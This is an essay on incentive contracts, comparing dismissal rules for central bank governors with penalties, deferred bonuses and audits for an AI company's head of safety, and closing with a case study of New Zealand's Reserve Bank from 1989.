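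Renewal can also make it harder to punish old mistakes, because a government that reappoints someone before the results of their decisions are known may give up its right to act on those results. Inflation responds slowly to interest rates, so the result of a decision made late in one term may appear in the next. *Dismissing top public officials* (2023), a post on the blog Croaking Cassandra about New Zealand's later law, casts doubt on whether the government could dismiss the governor, Adrian Orr, for failures in his first term, which had expired that March.

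Long terms have a different purpose. Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, found that long terms reduce the economic effect of surprise election results, because a new government cannot immediately install its own governor. But if the public's preferences change permanently, a long term leaves the country with a governor chosen to suit the old ones. Waller and Walsh also found that a conservative governor should have a longer term.

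A later comment, also titled *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, objected that a government chooses the governor's conservatism and term length together. With an inflation contract or target, the best degree of conservatism no longer depended on the term length. The government could then choose the term length for its effect on elections and rely on the contract or target to control inflation.

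Dismissal rules fit awkwardly with the usual idea of central bank independence. Walsh explains in *Central bank independence* (2005) that a widely used legal index rates a bank as more independent if its chief executive has a long term and cannot be dismissed. The trade publication Central Banking reported in *Many central banks have formal safeguards over firing governors* that most of the 34 central banks it surveyed had governors whom the government could not remove without serious cause.

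In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose what to aim for, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to get there. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence. A dismissal rule is compatible with that arrangement as long as the government can fire the governor for missing the target but not for the governor's choice of interest rates. Walsh's 2002 article treated such rules as a way to keep governors with long terms accountable.

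### McCallum's objection

All of this assumes that the government will enforce the rule. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), McCallum objected that a contract only moves the temptation to the government. He reasoned that if a central bank cannot bind itself, the central bank and the government together cannot bind themselves either. He also argued that a central bank can decide not to exploit the wage deal even when nothing binds it. If he was right about that, governments had less need of contracts.

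Walsh had raised the same difficulty himself, asking why a government that can commit to a contract can't commit to low inflation directly. He answered that an institution is harder to change than a policy. A government can cut interest rates in an afternoon, but to change a central bank's legal objective it may have to pass a new law, perhaps with a supermajority in parliament, or at least announce the change publicly. In *Goals versus Rules as Central Bank Performance Measures*, Walsh (2016) later described New Zealand's Act as changing the incentives of both the government and the central bank. The government could still change the bank's goal, but not secretly, and it could not interfere with how the bank pursued it.

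The disagreement is largely about how much the government would lose by changing or ignoring the contract. In the example, if it would lose nothing, the whole inflation bias of 2 remains, as McCallum feared. A prospective loss of 0.33 removes half the bias, and one of 1.33 removes all of it. Giordani and Spagnolo supported Walsh in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* by describing how political institutions can slow renegotiation, reduce the gains from it or prevent it.

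McCallum had implied that the government would fail to enforce the best contract. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, went further and argued that the government would never write it, because a government that cannot bind itself would choose terms that lead back to the usual inflation bias. In the example, the government faces the temptation once, so a moderate deterrent to changing the contract is enough. Bilbiie studied economies that continue for many years and found that such a deterrent only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract. He concluded that independence and reputation deserved more of the credit for low inflation.

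Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine took a position between the two in *Independent but Accountable*. They agreed with McCallum that a contract does not solve the problem if both sides can renegotiate it. But they argued that renegotiation can be very visible, so a government that gives in risks its reputation. On this view, the contract is useful mainly because it makes a broken promise easy to see.

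That seems the most defensible version of Walsh's reply. Publicity hurts a government only if voters or unions dislike what they learn, and during a recession many people may welcome a higher limit. A government can also avoid this harm by leaving the target alone and accepting a weak excuse for missing it. Walsh warned that New Zealand's central bank had moved to redefine its measure of inflation to stay within the range. The reply explains how a contract can reduce the inflation bias, but not why a government would always enforce it.

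### When the employer enforces the contract

McCallum's objection is stronger inside an AI company. Suppose a company promises to dismiss its head of AI safety if a model that person approved causes serious harm. The company makes the promise before the release, when it wants customers and regulators to trust it, but decides whether to keep the promise afterwards, when it has already earned money from the model. Dismissal would also effectively admit that the release was a mistake, which might help people who want to sue.

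A company also does not face the automatic penalty of higher wage claims, and its customers may never learn that the head of safety missed a target. In the trigger-strategy calculation, the company still gains from breaking the promise but avoids much of the future loss, so even a patient company might break it.

The power to dismiss can also discourage caution. A head of safety who delays a profitable model immediately and visibly costs the company money, while the harm they may have prevented remains hypothetical. If the company can remove them for any reason, it has more to gain by removing someone too cautious than someone too lenient. An ambitious appointee will notice this, whatever the contract says about accidents. A central bank governor would face the same pressure if the minister could fire them for refusing to cut interest rates before an election.

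The argument assumes that the company expects to gain more from faster release than it would lose from an accident. A company that feared losing its largest customers, or its licence to operate, would have stronger reason to enforce the contract. Companies may also differ in how much they care about the harm itself. But an outsider cannot easily tell which kind of company has made the promise.

A company could make its promise more credible by giving up some control over the contract. It could publish the contract and every change to it, limit the grounds for removal as New Zealand's Act did, and let someone with no stake in the company's profits decide whether the head of safety has met the terms. McCallum's question would then apply to that person, and the answer would depend on who appoints them and whether the company can replace them after an unwelcome decision.

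## Theory: contracts when failures are rare and hard to attribute

If a governor sets interest rates badly for several years, the effect is usually visible in the price index. Walsh thought a central bank's performance was easy enough to measure over the longer run for high-powered incentives to suit it. A head of AI safety could do the job badly for ten years without a serious accident, or have one in the first month despite doing the job well.

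Suppose an AI company has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and careful work by its head of safety cuts this to 1 per cent. The board cannot see whether the head is careful. Care costs the head the equivalent of $200,000 a year in long hours, quarrels with colleagues, and delayed launches that reduce the value of the head's shares. These numbers are invented, and a real board would have to guess them.

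### A penalty of $20 million

Care lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, so it saves the head 0.01 × P a year if the penalty for a disaster is P. The head will take care only if

0.01 × P ≥ $200,000, which means P ≥ $20 million

That is about 36 years of the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) derives the same rule for managers who can secretly neglect safety. The penalty must be at least the manager's gain from neglect divided by the resulting rise in the probability of a loss. The formula does not include the damage done by the disaster. The penalty has to be large because neglect raises the probability of a disaster only slightly.

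Dismissal is a much smaller penalty. Five years' salary is about $2.8 million, and the prospect of losing it would make the head careful only if care cost less than about $28,000 a year.

Few employees could pay a $20 million fine. Nobody can lose more than they have, which caps any penalty. Economists call this limited liability. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, likewise used the agent's wealth to set a lower bound on what a contract could pay.

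The company could instead offer a reward, paying the head $20 million for every year without a disaster. A careful head would collect it in 99 years out of 100, so the company would spend an average of $19.8 million a year to obtain care that costs the head $200,000. This is worthwhile for the company only if a disaster would cost it about $2 billion or more. If it expected to bear only $1 billion of the harm, it would do better to offer no reward and accept a careless head, even if the public bore another $100 billion.

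### How little a disaster reveals

Suppose half of all heads are careful, and boards dismiss any head who has a disaster within five years. The chance of a disaster in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent with care and 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent without it, so about a third of the dismissed heads are careful. Nine out of ten careless heads finish the five years without a disaster and keep their jobs. A clean five-year record should raise a board's confidence that its head is careful from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent.

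A longer record would help, but it would have to be very long. Suppose the board counts disasters and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of condemning a careful head and an 80 per cent chance of catching a careless one. These are common standards in statistics. A one-sided test for Poisson counts, using the normal approximation, gives the number of years needed:

T = [(1.645 × √0.01 + 0.842 × √0.02) / 0.01]² ≈ 800

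In 800 years, careful heads would have about 8 disasters and careless ones about 16. An exact calculation gives roughly 900 years rather than 800.

If the $20 million penalty works, every head is careful, including any head who has to pay it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes this oddity in contracts generally. The best contract rewards and punishes as if the employer were inferring the agent's effort from the result, even though the employer already knows that the contract will make the agent try hard. The penalty makes the head careful before any disaster happens. Afterwards, a board may be reluctant to ruin someone it believes was careful, but if it relents, the next head has less reason to fear the penalty.

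The economist James Mirrlees described a case in which rare, enormous penalties work almost perfectly. In his case, an agent's output equals their effort plus normally distributed luck. Extremely low output is then overwhelming evidence of low effort, so the employer can reserve a severe punishment for it and almost never punish a hard worker. A disaster in the AI example is also extreme, but it is weak evidence of carelessness because it is only twice as likely under a careless head as under a careful one. Mirrlees's scheme also needs punishments of unlimited severity, which limited liability rules out.

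### Using every sign of care

Holmström's 1979 article suggests looking for better evidence. According to his informativeness principle, which Steven Shavell also derived that year, another signal can improve a contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. The signal can be very imperfect. It can also be something the agent doesn't control, such as the state of the market, if it helps the employer separate effort from luck.

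Holmström illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss gives no further evidence about the locks. The customer should therefore pay a fixed sum after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest. By the same reasoning, a head's penalty should not grow with the damage unless care also limits the damage, although public anger probably will grow with it.

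Suppose an auditor can check each year whether the head completed a list of required safety tests. A careful head fails the audit 5 per cent of the time, because of lost records or a sick colleague, and a careless one fails it 80 per cent of the time. If the board penalises failed audits directly, a penalty of about $267,000, less than half a year's salary, is enough, because carelessness raises the chance of paying it by 75 percentage points and so raises the expected penalty by $200,000. The audit is a process measure, which records whether the head took the required steps, whereas a count of disasters is an outcome measure.

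The principle ignores the cost of collecting a signal. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from more precise measurement fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. A company might therefore gain little from an expensive audit if its head of AI safety would be careful anyway, but the board would need to know this before deciding against the audit.

### Near misses and the reason to hide them

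Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, also provide information about care. Suppose that they happen 50 times as often as disasters and that care halves their number too. A careful head then has one every two years on average, and a careless head one every year. The same statistical test needs about 16 years of records instead of 800, or 18 by the exact calculation. This is still longer than most people stay in a job, but the board can set a useful fine without judging the head's whole career. A fine of $400,000 per near miss makes care worthwhile, because care prevents half a near miss a year.

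| What triggers the penalty | Yearly frequency with care | Yearly frequency without care | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster | 1% | 2% | $20 million |
| A disaster in a year with a failed audit | 0.05% | 1.6% | $12.9 million |
| A near miss | 0.5 events | 1 event | $400,000 |
| A failed audit | 5% | 80% | $267,000 |

The third row assumes that the board hears about every near miss. The head's staff may be the only people who know that a model almost escaped its restrictions or almost gave a user dangerous instructions. If outsiders would discover only one hidden near miss in ten, the fine for hiding one has to be at least $4 million, or about seven years' salary, to make the head report it and pay the $400,000 fine instead. Limited liability then becomes an obstacle again. Concealment also deprives engineers of information they could use to prevent the next disaster, so a fine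 on near misses could leave the company less safe than no fine.

Holmström met a milder version of this problem in his first job, at the Finnish company Ahlstrom. Headquarters sent him round its factories to collect data for a model to help divide investment money among them. The managers wanted to know which numbers would get their factory its share. He later analysed a measure that an agent can raise either by useful work or by manipulation. Stronger incentives increase both. If the two are equally easy and the burden of each on the agent rises with the square of the effort, the best incentive is half as strong as it would be if manipulation were impossible.

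A board could reward the head for reporting near misses, but it would then receive reports of trivial ones. It could also leave reported near misses out of the head's pay and penalise only concealment. This would avoid discouraging reports, but the board could no longer use near misses to measure the head's care. Reports from people who do not work for the head, such as customers or outside testers, avoid some of the conflict. Studies of other industries can help show whether employees hide accidents when their pay depends on them.

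### Work that nobody can measure

The audit in the example seems inexpensive, but it covers only the tests on the list. A head of safety should also look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and an auditor can't easily tell how hard the head is looking.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their attention among several tasks. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this risk can justify a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work accurately and the agent responds strongly to incentives.

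Their argument builds on a simple model of one task, in which the agent receives a share α of the measured result. The best share is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. If rσ²c″ is 1, the agent should receive half of each extra dollar. If σ² then becomes nine times as large, the share falls to a tenth.

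The agent may also have a second task that takes time from the first. If the employer needs some of both and the agent cares only about the total hours worked, an extra hour on either task must pay the same, or the agent will do only the better-paid one. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, it cannot reward it, so it should not reward the first one either. This works only if the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

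The informativeness principle seems to imply the opposite, that the board should use the audit because it gives some information about how careful the head is. The two results differ because the principle comes from a model in which the agent chooses only how hard to work, whereas a head of safety also chooses what to work on. The $267,000 penalty is probably a good idea if the listed tests catch most dangers, but if the worst dangers are unlisted, it could make the company less safe by drawing the head's attention away from them.

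A board can also encourage unmeasured work by weakening the incentives that compete with it. Suppose care costs the head $200,000 a year, $150,000 of it because delayed launches reduce the value of their shares. If the company pays them in cash instead, care costs only $50,000 a year, and the necessary penalty for a disaster falls from $20 million to $5 million. The head then has less of a stake in the company's commercial success, but that is mostly other people's job.

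Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommended grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure. One person could run the listed tests, with pay that depends on the audit, and another could look for unknown dangers on a fixed salary. Splitting the work this way would weaken the case for a single head with a single performance contract. Walsh, citing later work by the same two economists, noted that an agent with several objectives should usually have low-powered incentives and less freedom to act.

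### Paying later

The reward of $20 million for each year without a disaster is wasteful partly because the head keeps it whatever happens next. Suppose the company instead promises one bonus after five years, and if a disaster happens before then, it cancels the bonus and dismisses the head. A bonus of about $21.6 million is enough to keep the head careful throughout, because they risk losing the same money every year. It has to exceed $20 million because a careful head may still lose it through bad luck in a later year. The company's average cost falls from $19.8 million a year to about $4.1 million, which is still well above the average of about $1.5 million reported for stock-based pay at OpenAI. This calculation assumes that the head doesn't mind waiting or bearing the risk.

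Deferral has another advantage when today's decisions cause harm years later. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, asked how long an employer should wait before paying for such a decision. An agent without a strong claim to higher pay should receive a bonus only after the history that is most favourable to them, which in the case of disasters means that none has happened. The value of that history as evidence after t years is

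I(t) = 1 − S₀(t) / S₁(t)

where S₁ is the probability of having had no disaster if the agent was careful, and S₀ is the same probability if the agent was careless.

In the example, suppose the head decides once, before release, whether to spend the equivalent of $200,000 on making a model safe. Doing so cuts the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent for as long as customers use the model. I(t) is then about 1 per cent after one year and 9.5 per cent after ten. The promised bonus has to be worth $200,000 divided by I(t) to the head, which is about $20 million if the company pays after one year and $2.1 million if it pays after ten.

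Waiting has a cost, because most people value a distant payment less than their employer does. The employer should pay the bonus once I(t) grows, in percentage terms, no faster than the difference between their annual discount rates. If the head's discount rate is 10 percentage points higher than the company's, the best date is about nine and a half years after release. The bonus then costs the company $5.7 million in present value, compared with $22 million if it pays after one year. If the difference is only 5 points, the best date is after about 18 years.

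These are long periods for an industry where OpenAI's head of preparedness had new responsibilities within months. Because the bonus depends on a past decision, the company could still pay it after the head leaves, but the former head would then lose money if a successor handled the model badly. Once the company withdraws the model, careful and careless work carry the same risk, so another year without a failure is no evidence that the head was careful. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best contract pays sooner when the agent has better outside offers. It may need two payment dates, an early one mainly to persuade the agent to accept the job and a later one to make them careful. Agents who dislike risk should receive payments spread over more dates.

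*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014), an earlier article by the same economists, considers an agent in the financial sector who must win new business and also check it diligently. The employer sees the new business immediately but learns only gradually how diligent the agent was. A company has the same problem if it pays its head of AI safety for completing tests on schedule and discovers years later whether the tests were any good.

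### When the head has little left to lose

A deferred bonus can deter neglect only while the head still expects to receive it. Once a disaster wipes out the bonus, a head who stays has much less reason to be careful, at a time when the company may especially need care.

Biais and colleagues addressed this problem by changing the scale of the business as well as the manager's pay. In their model, losses are large and rare, the manager's effort makes them less likely, and the manager cannot pay for them. The employer keeps a running account of the future pay the manager can expect. The account grows while nothing goes wrong, and payments start only once it reaches a certain level. Each loss cuts the account by the minimum penalty and suspends payment.

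In the AI example, the head must always have at least $20 million in the account. Suppose it contains $30 million when a disaster happens. The penalty takes $20 million, leaving $10 million, which is too little to deter neglect at the company's present size. If the company halves its risky activity, and care then costs the head half as much, $10 million is enough again. As the account recovers, the company can expand. If the account had contained $40 million or more before the disaster, the company would not have to shrink.

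After a serious failure, a board could apply this by restricting which models the company may release, as well as cutting the head's pay. But shrinking a profitable business hurts everyone, including the board that has to order it. Biais and colleagues assumed that the employer can commit to the contract in advance, which McCallum questioned for governments. They suggested that regulators could use such contracts for banks, where the state can order the business to shrink. They also assumed that the burden of taking care is proportional to the size of the business, whereas an AI company can have many customers for a single dangerous model.

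### Shared blame

Disasters often have several causes. Suppose the AI company hires an outside contractor to test its models, and the yearly risk is 1 per cent if the head and the contractor are both careful but 2 per cent if either is careless. Care costs each of them $200,000 a year. Each then needs a separate penalty of $20 million. If the company splits one such penalty between them, being careful reduces each one's expected penalty by only $100,000 a year, so neither will be careful. And if the head expects the contractor to be careless, no penalty for disasters will make the head careful, because the head's care then makes no difference to the risk.

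Assigning blame correctly would solve part of the problem, but an investigation may not find the cause. If investigators can trace only one disaster in four to the head's work, and the board punishes the head only in those cases, the penalty has to rise from $20 million to $80 million.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer who can pay separately for performance in each task should make one person responsible for each one. This seems to favour a single head of safety, but a disaster is the joint result of many tasks, some of them in other companies, and naming one responsible person does not show how much that person contributed.

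Comparing companies might help identify bad luck. If three AI companies suffer similar attacks in the same month, their heads of safety were probably unlucky, and the informativeness principle implies a smaller penalty for all of them. Holmström warns that comparing agents who work together can discourage cooperation or lead to collusion. Heads of safety at rival companies would have less reason to tell each other about new dangers if a competitor's accident made their own record look better.

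### Harm too large to punish

Some disasters would also make the penalty impossible to collect, because the company might be bankrupt, the courts might not be working, or the head might be dead. If this is true of half the disasters that care prevents, the penalty for the other half must double to $40 million. If it is true of all of them, no penalty after the event can have any effect.

The employer faces a similar limit. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and compares the possible damage with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company that can lose at most its own value has too little reason to prevent larger harm, and so too little reason to write a strict contract for its head of safety. Friedman proposes making the other AI companies pay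 whatever the responsible one cannot, so that they have a reason to watch each other.

The company could place the head's deferred pay with an outside trustee, where the company's creditors could not reach it and the trustee could cancel it even if the company failed. This would keep the penalty enforceable after a disaster that destroyed the company, but not after one that also destroyed the trustee. For the largest disasters, the board would have to collect penalties beforehand, for failed audits, hidden near misses or other signs of neglect. It would then be relying on measures that nobody has been able to check against an actual disaster of that kind.

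### A head who approves nothing

The example has so far assumed that the company will release its models anyway. If the head can veto releases, they can avoid the penalty for disasters by blocking them. With the $20 million penalty, a careful head who allows a release pays an average of $200,000 a year in penalties, and taking care costs them another $200,000. Blocking the release costs them nothing, so they will block every model, including one that would save thousands of lives.

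Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed a similar danger when an agent owns a machine and gains from keeping it in good condition. The agent may use it too cautiously or spend too much time maintaining it, so the employer should pay more for output. The AI company could likewise pay the head $400,000 a year for each model in use. This would not weaken the incentive to be careful, because careful and careless heads would both receive it. The head would then approve a model whenever its yearly risk, with care, was 1 per cent or less. A payment of $1 million would raise the limit to 4 per cent.

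But the head would apply the same limit to a model that assists cancer researchers and to a slightly better chatbot. To get both decisions right, the payment would have to rise with the model's value to the public, much as Walsh's inflation contract needed a governor who weighed unemployment as society did. The company can measure its revenue from a model far more easily than the public benefit. But if it tied the payment to revenue, the head would again be tempted to release too early, which the penalty was supposed to correct.

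## Case study: New Zealand's Reserve Bank from 1989

New Zealand's 1989 Act put a version of the dismissal rule into practice. For nearly thirty years, the governor of the Reserve Bank had a numerical inflation target and sole authority over the policy meant to meet it, and could legally be removed for missing it. Inflation went over the limit in 1995 and again in 1996, and the governor kept his job both times. The minister's reasons for not dismissing him matter for AI safety because a price index is a far better measure than anything an AI company has for safety.

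### Ministers and department heads

Before 1989 the finance minister controlled monetary policy, and by law the bank had to pursue growth, employment, trade and stable prices together. Inflation was mostly between 10 and 20 per cent a year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Transparent Monetary Policy* (Haworth, Kostanyan and Laxton, 2019). Successive governments promised to reduce it, then backed away because of the short-term economic harm.

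Robert Muldoon, who was both prime minister and finance minister until 1984, had a reputation for using the Reserve Bank to win elections. Don Brash, the bank's governor from 1988 to 2002, recalled in *Interview with Donald Brash* (Levy, 1999) that the next finance minister, Roger Douglas, asked officials for a way of "Muldoon-proofing" monetary policy. Arthur Grimes, an economist at the bank, went abroad to study other central banks. In 1988 Douglas promised Parliament that no future politician would manipulate the bank "without facing the full force of public scrutiny", a speech quoted in *Legislating for independence* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia. Both the promise and the law that followed left ministers free to interfere if they did so openly.

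The idea of making one official answerable came from a wider reform of the civil service. Heads of government departments had held permanent posts, and ministers found it almost impossible to remove weak performers. From 1988 department heads worked on fixed-term contracts with performance agreements, and had more freedom to hire, dismiss and pay their own staff.

These agreements were meant to hold department heads responsible for outputs rather than outcomes. Michael Reddell, a former Reserve Bank economist, explains the distinction in *Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (Reddell, 2015). An output is something a department directly controls, such as the hours its officers spend on traffic patrol. An outcome is a result the public wants, such as less crime, which also depends on many things outside the department's control.

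Because the Reserve Bank could not fully control inflation, some Treasury officials wanted to judge the governor by the growth of the money base, roughly the notes and bank reserves that the Reserve Bank issues. The bank could have hit such a target exactly, and anyone could have checked. But nobody found a reliable link between the money base and inflation, so a governor could have met the target every year while prices rose quickly. The government chose to judge the governor by inflation and accepted that luck would affect the result.

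Reddell also points out that the law's designers held conflicting views. Economists who favoured independent central banks wanted to protect the public from ministers, so the Act gave the governor independence. Civil service reformers wanted to protect ministers and the public from officials, so the Act gave the minister the power to dismiss the governor. But a minister who wanted too much inflation would have little reason to dismiss a governor for producing it. McCallum's objection to inflation contracts therefore applied to the Act from the beginning.

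### What the law required

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* gave monetary policy a single objective, "stability in the general level of prices". It left the numerical target to a policy targets agreement, which the minister and the candidate for governor had to settle before any appointment or reappointment. The minister then had to publish the agreement and lay it before Parliament. A candidate who thought the target impossible could decline to sign, but would then not be appointed.

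The governor decided how to meet the target without needing approval from the board, the minister or the Treasury. At least every six months, the bank had to publish a statement, signed by the governor, that explained its policy and the reasons for it and assessed how it had carried out policy since the previous statement.

The minister could order the bank to pursue an economic objective other than price stability for up to 12 months, and could renew the order. The minister had to publish the order and agree new targets with the governor within 30 days. In *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*, a 1996 conference paper, Brash gave the example of a minister who wants lower interest rates before an election. The minister would have to announce that the country was giving up price stability for a year. This would alarm investors, and interest rates would rise instead and the currency would fall.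 David Caygill, the minister who took the Act through Parliament, thought this compulsory openness was at least as important as the governor's freedom to set policy.

The Act also let a minister direct the bank's foreign currency trading to move the exchange rate. If this made the inflation target impossible to meet, the governor could say so in writing. The bank then no longer had to meet the old target, and the governor and minister had a month to agree on a new one. If the direction conflicted with price stability itself, the governor could refuse unless the minister used the public override. A head of AI safety whose chief executive releases a model against their advice would need a similar clause, under which a written warning ends their responsibility for the result.

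The board of directors monitored the governor but did not make monetary policy. The minister appointed its outside members and could appoint as governor only someone the board had recommended. The directors had to constantly review the governor's performance and tell the minister in writing if it was inadequate, and they could recommend dismissal. Until Parliament changed the law in 2003, the governor chaired this board and so led the body that assessed his own performance. Scoop's *Reserve Bank Amendment Act* (2003), a news release, described this conflict of interest, which Lars Svensson had noted in a review of monetary policy two years earlier.

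The minister could advise the Governor-General, who formally made the decision, to remove the governor on any of nine grounds. One was inadequate performance "in ensuring that the Bank achieves the policy targets", which is not quite the same as missing the target. Others included mismanaging the bank's resources, obstructing the board, and serious neglect of duty or misconduct. The minister did not need a recommendation from the board but had to be "satisfied" that a ground existed.

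In Walsh's model of the Act, the governor is dismissed if inflation exceeds a critical level. The Act itself set no such level and let the minister decide whether to dismiss him. Because the grounds were "inadequate" performance, a governor who missed the target could argue that he had done his job well.

### Excuses, and who calculated them

Caygill and Brash signed the first policy targets agreement in March 1990 (New Zealand Gazette, *Education and Finance Notices*, 1990). It called for inflation of 0 to 2 per cent by the year ending December 1992. Listed supply shocks, such as a jump in import prices, would reopen the target. A change in indirect taxes other than the goods and services tax counted only if it moved prices by at least half a percentage point. The agreement excused only the direct effect on prices. If a tax rise added one point to prices, the governor could let that point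 through, but not the effect of wage claims that followed. The agreement also did not excuse inflation caused by higher domestic wages or profit margins.

The National Party took office later that year. It had campaigned for the same range but thought the deadline was too soon, and Brash agreed to move it to December 1993. He considered the crisis before the Gulf War another reason for delay, because it threatened to raise oil prices. Inflation entered the range in 1991, ahead of both deadlines.

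The new agreement, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991), also changed the treatment of shocks. The minister and governor no longer had to negotiate a new target after each one. Inflation could leave the target range, and the bank had to publish an estimate of how much the shock had contributed and explain what it was doing to keep the effect temporary. This was quicker, but it meant that the bank itself calculated how much of a missed target was excused.

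The bank called what remained after these deductions "underlying" inflation. Government statisticians compiled the consumer price index, and the bank decided which shocks were large enough to take out of it. It left out oil prices in 1990–91 and 1994, and timber prices in 1993–94. Early in 1995 the bank forecast that inflation in the published index would exceed 3 per cent that year, while underlying inflation would peak at 1.9 per cent, just inside the target range. These forecasts prompted Walsh's warning about redefining inflation to stay within the range.

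The bank had a fair reason to adjust the index. New Zealand's index included mortgage interest, so when the governor raised interest rates to reduce inflation, the index at first went up. A governor who followed it literally would have had to respond to the effects of his own policy. The bank's own measure also soon showed a breach, which would be unlikely if the bank had chosen the deductions only to protect Brash. Still, a measure that the agent adjusts is weaker evidence than one that an outsider compiles. By 1999 the agreement dealt with the mortgage problem through a fixed definition, using a consumer price index that excluded interest costs. A company that let its head of AI safety decide which incidents were the fault of customers would probably have a worse version of the same problem, because it would have no published index for comparison.

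### Over the limit in 1995 and 1996

In 1993 Brash told BBC radio that he expected the government to sack him if inflation rose above 2 per cent, according to Te Ara's *Independence and supervision*. By April 1995 some forecasters expected inflation to exceed 2 per cent. A Wellington newspaper announced that the bank was losing its battle with inflation and that this cast doubt on Brash's future, in a headline that the Listener's *Banking on Inflation* (1995) called nearly hysterical.

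Underlying inflation reached 2.2 per cent in the year to June 1995. The immediate cause was bad weather in May, which raised fruit and vegetable prices by about 40 per cent in a month. This added only a fraction of a point to the whole index, but inflation was already at 1.8 or 1.9 per cent. Brash told Levy that, with six weeks left in the quarter, no change in interest rates could have offset the price rise.

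Brash could have left himself more room, though. The bank had not acted on earlier projections of 1.7 to 1.9 per cent inflation. In *An address to the Canterbury Employers Chamber of Commerce*, Brash (1996) admitted that the bank had tightened policy too little in 1994 and possibly in 1995. It had raised interest rates a great deal in 1994, and many people had attacked it for doing so when underlying inflation was only 1.5 per cent.

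Inflation fell back to 2.0 per cent in the second half of 1995. That December the bank projected that inflation would drift down to 1.3 per cent in about a year. Instead it stayed slightly above the target throughout 1996 and was 2.4 per cent for the year to December.

After the breach the finance minister wrote to the board's non-executive directors to ask whether the governor's performance had been adequate. "Should we fire this guy?" was how Brash summarised the letter. The directors' reply was public too. They carried out two formal reviews, which Brash described in his 1996 paper. In each they examined:

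- the causes of the excess inflation;
- the bank's policy a year or so earlier, when higher interest rates might have prevented it, and the reasons for that policy at the time;
- the quality of the bank's decisions and forecasting methods;
- whether inflation was likely to return to the range promptly.

Both times they found in his favour, and the minister accepted their judgement. Brash thought it helped that policy had been visibly tight since 1994 and that the bank had been more pessimistic about inflation than most other forecasters. It also mattered that the agreement required him to run policy "with the intention" of keeping inflation in the range, so a figure outside the range did not by itself break it.

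Te Ara gives another explanation, that Brash kept his job because inflation was still far below the levels of the 1970s and 1980s. Both explanations may be true, but they imply different contracts. If the directors judged only his decisions, a careless governor might have lost the job with inflation at 2.2 per cent. If they compared his record with inflation under Muldoon, the real limit was unwritten and well above 2 per cent.

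According to Brash, the directors used inflation, an outcome measure, to decide when to investigate, then relied largely on process measures to decide whether he was at fault. Holmström's informativeness principle supports this, since a governor's forecasts and interest rate decisions provide information about his conduct that an inflation figure alone does not. Under Svensson's proposal to judge a bank by its own forecast, a projection of 1.3 per cent would have counted in Brash's favour, although inflation turned out to be 2.4 per cent. The directors asked whether the forecasting methods were sound, which suited a case in which the forecast had failed and guards against a governor who makes convenient forecasts.

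An investigation of this kind needs directors who understand the work, and a governor can satisfy it more easily than a numerical target. Brash, who had passed the reviews himself, insisted that they were not "hollow" and that the minister and directors had made their approval conditional on inflation returning to the range. Outsiders could read the letters, but not all the material behind them. When a journalist asked for the minutes of the board meeting of 14 December 1995, the Ombudsman found good reason to withhold them. The Ombudsman's *Request for minutes and any report of meeting of Reserve Bank Board* explains that publishing private views from the bank's files could confuse financial markets, and that good forecasts depend on vigorous internal debate.

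The breach led the bank to aim for the middle of the range six to eight quarters ahead, because a forecast near the edge left no room for bad weather. Brash also believed that the public target had made the bank take hard decisions earlier than it would have under the old law. This is difficult to test, because nobody can observe what he would have done without the threat.

### Why the governor had no inflation bonus

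Many people outside New Zealand wrongly believed that Brash's pay fell when inflation rose. A French national exam once included a multiple-choice question, with no correct option, on whether New Zealand's governor was always a former finance minister, held the post for life, or had a salary inversely linked to inflation.

The Act's designers saw the theoretical appeal of linking the governor's pay to inflation, but rejected the idea because bringing inflation down usually raises unemployment for a time. Brash told Levy there was a risk that he, as governor, would receive a six-figure bonus just as unemployment peaked. Unemployment did reach about 11 per cent in the early 1990s, around the time inflation came into the range and the bonus would have been due.

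Under Walsh's contract, the governor's gains and losses even out over time, but a minister has to defend each payment in the year it is made. An AI company might face a smaller version of this problem if it paid its head of safety a bonus for holding back a model when the delay had reduced other employees' bonuses.

In practice the minister set Brash's pay on the directors' advice, and Brash's contract aimed for a level comparable with the private sector. After inflation breached the target, the directors recommended a lower figure than they might otherwise have done. His pay was therefore linked to inflation, but only weakly, and the link depended on the directors' judgement after the event. This let them respond to a breach that did not justify dismissal. However, Brash could not have calculated in advance how much another tenth of a point of inflation would cost him, as a governor is supposed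 to be able to do under a linear contract.

Inflation affected the bank's budget more directly. Before the Act, the bank kept as much of the income from issuing currency as it wanted and passed the rest to the Treasury. Brash recalled that the bank had been overstaffed and inefficient, as he thought many central banks were. The Act replaced this arrangement with a five-year spending agreement, so the bank did not have to ask the minister for money every year.

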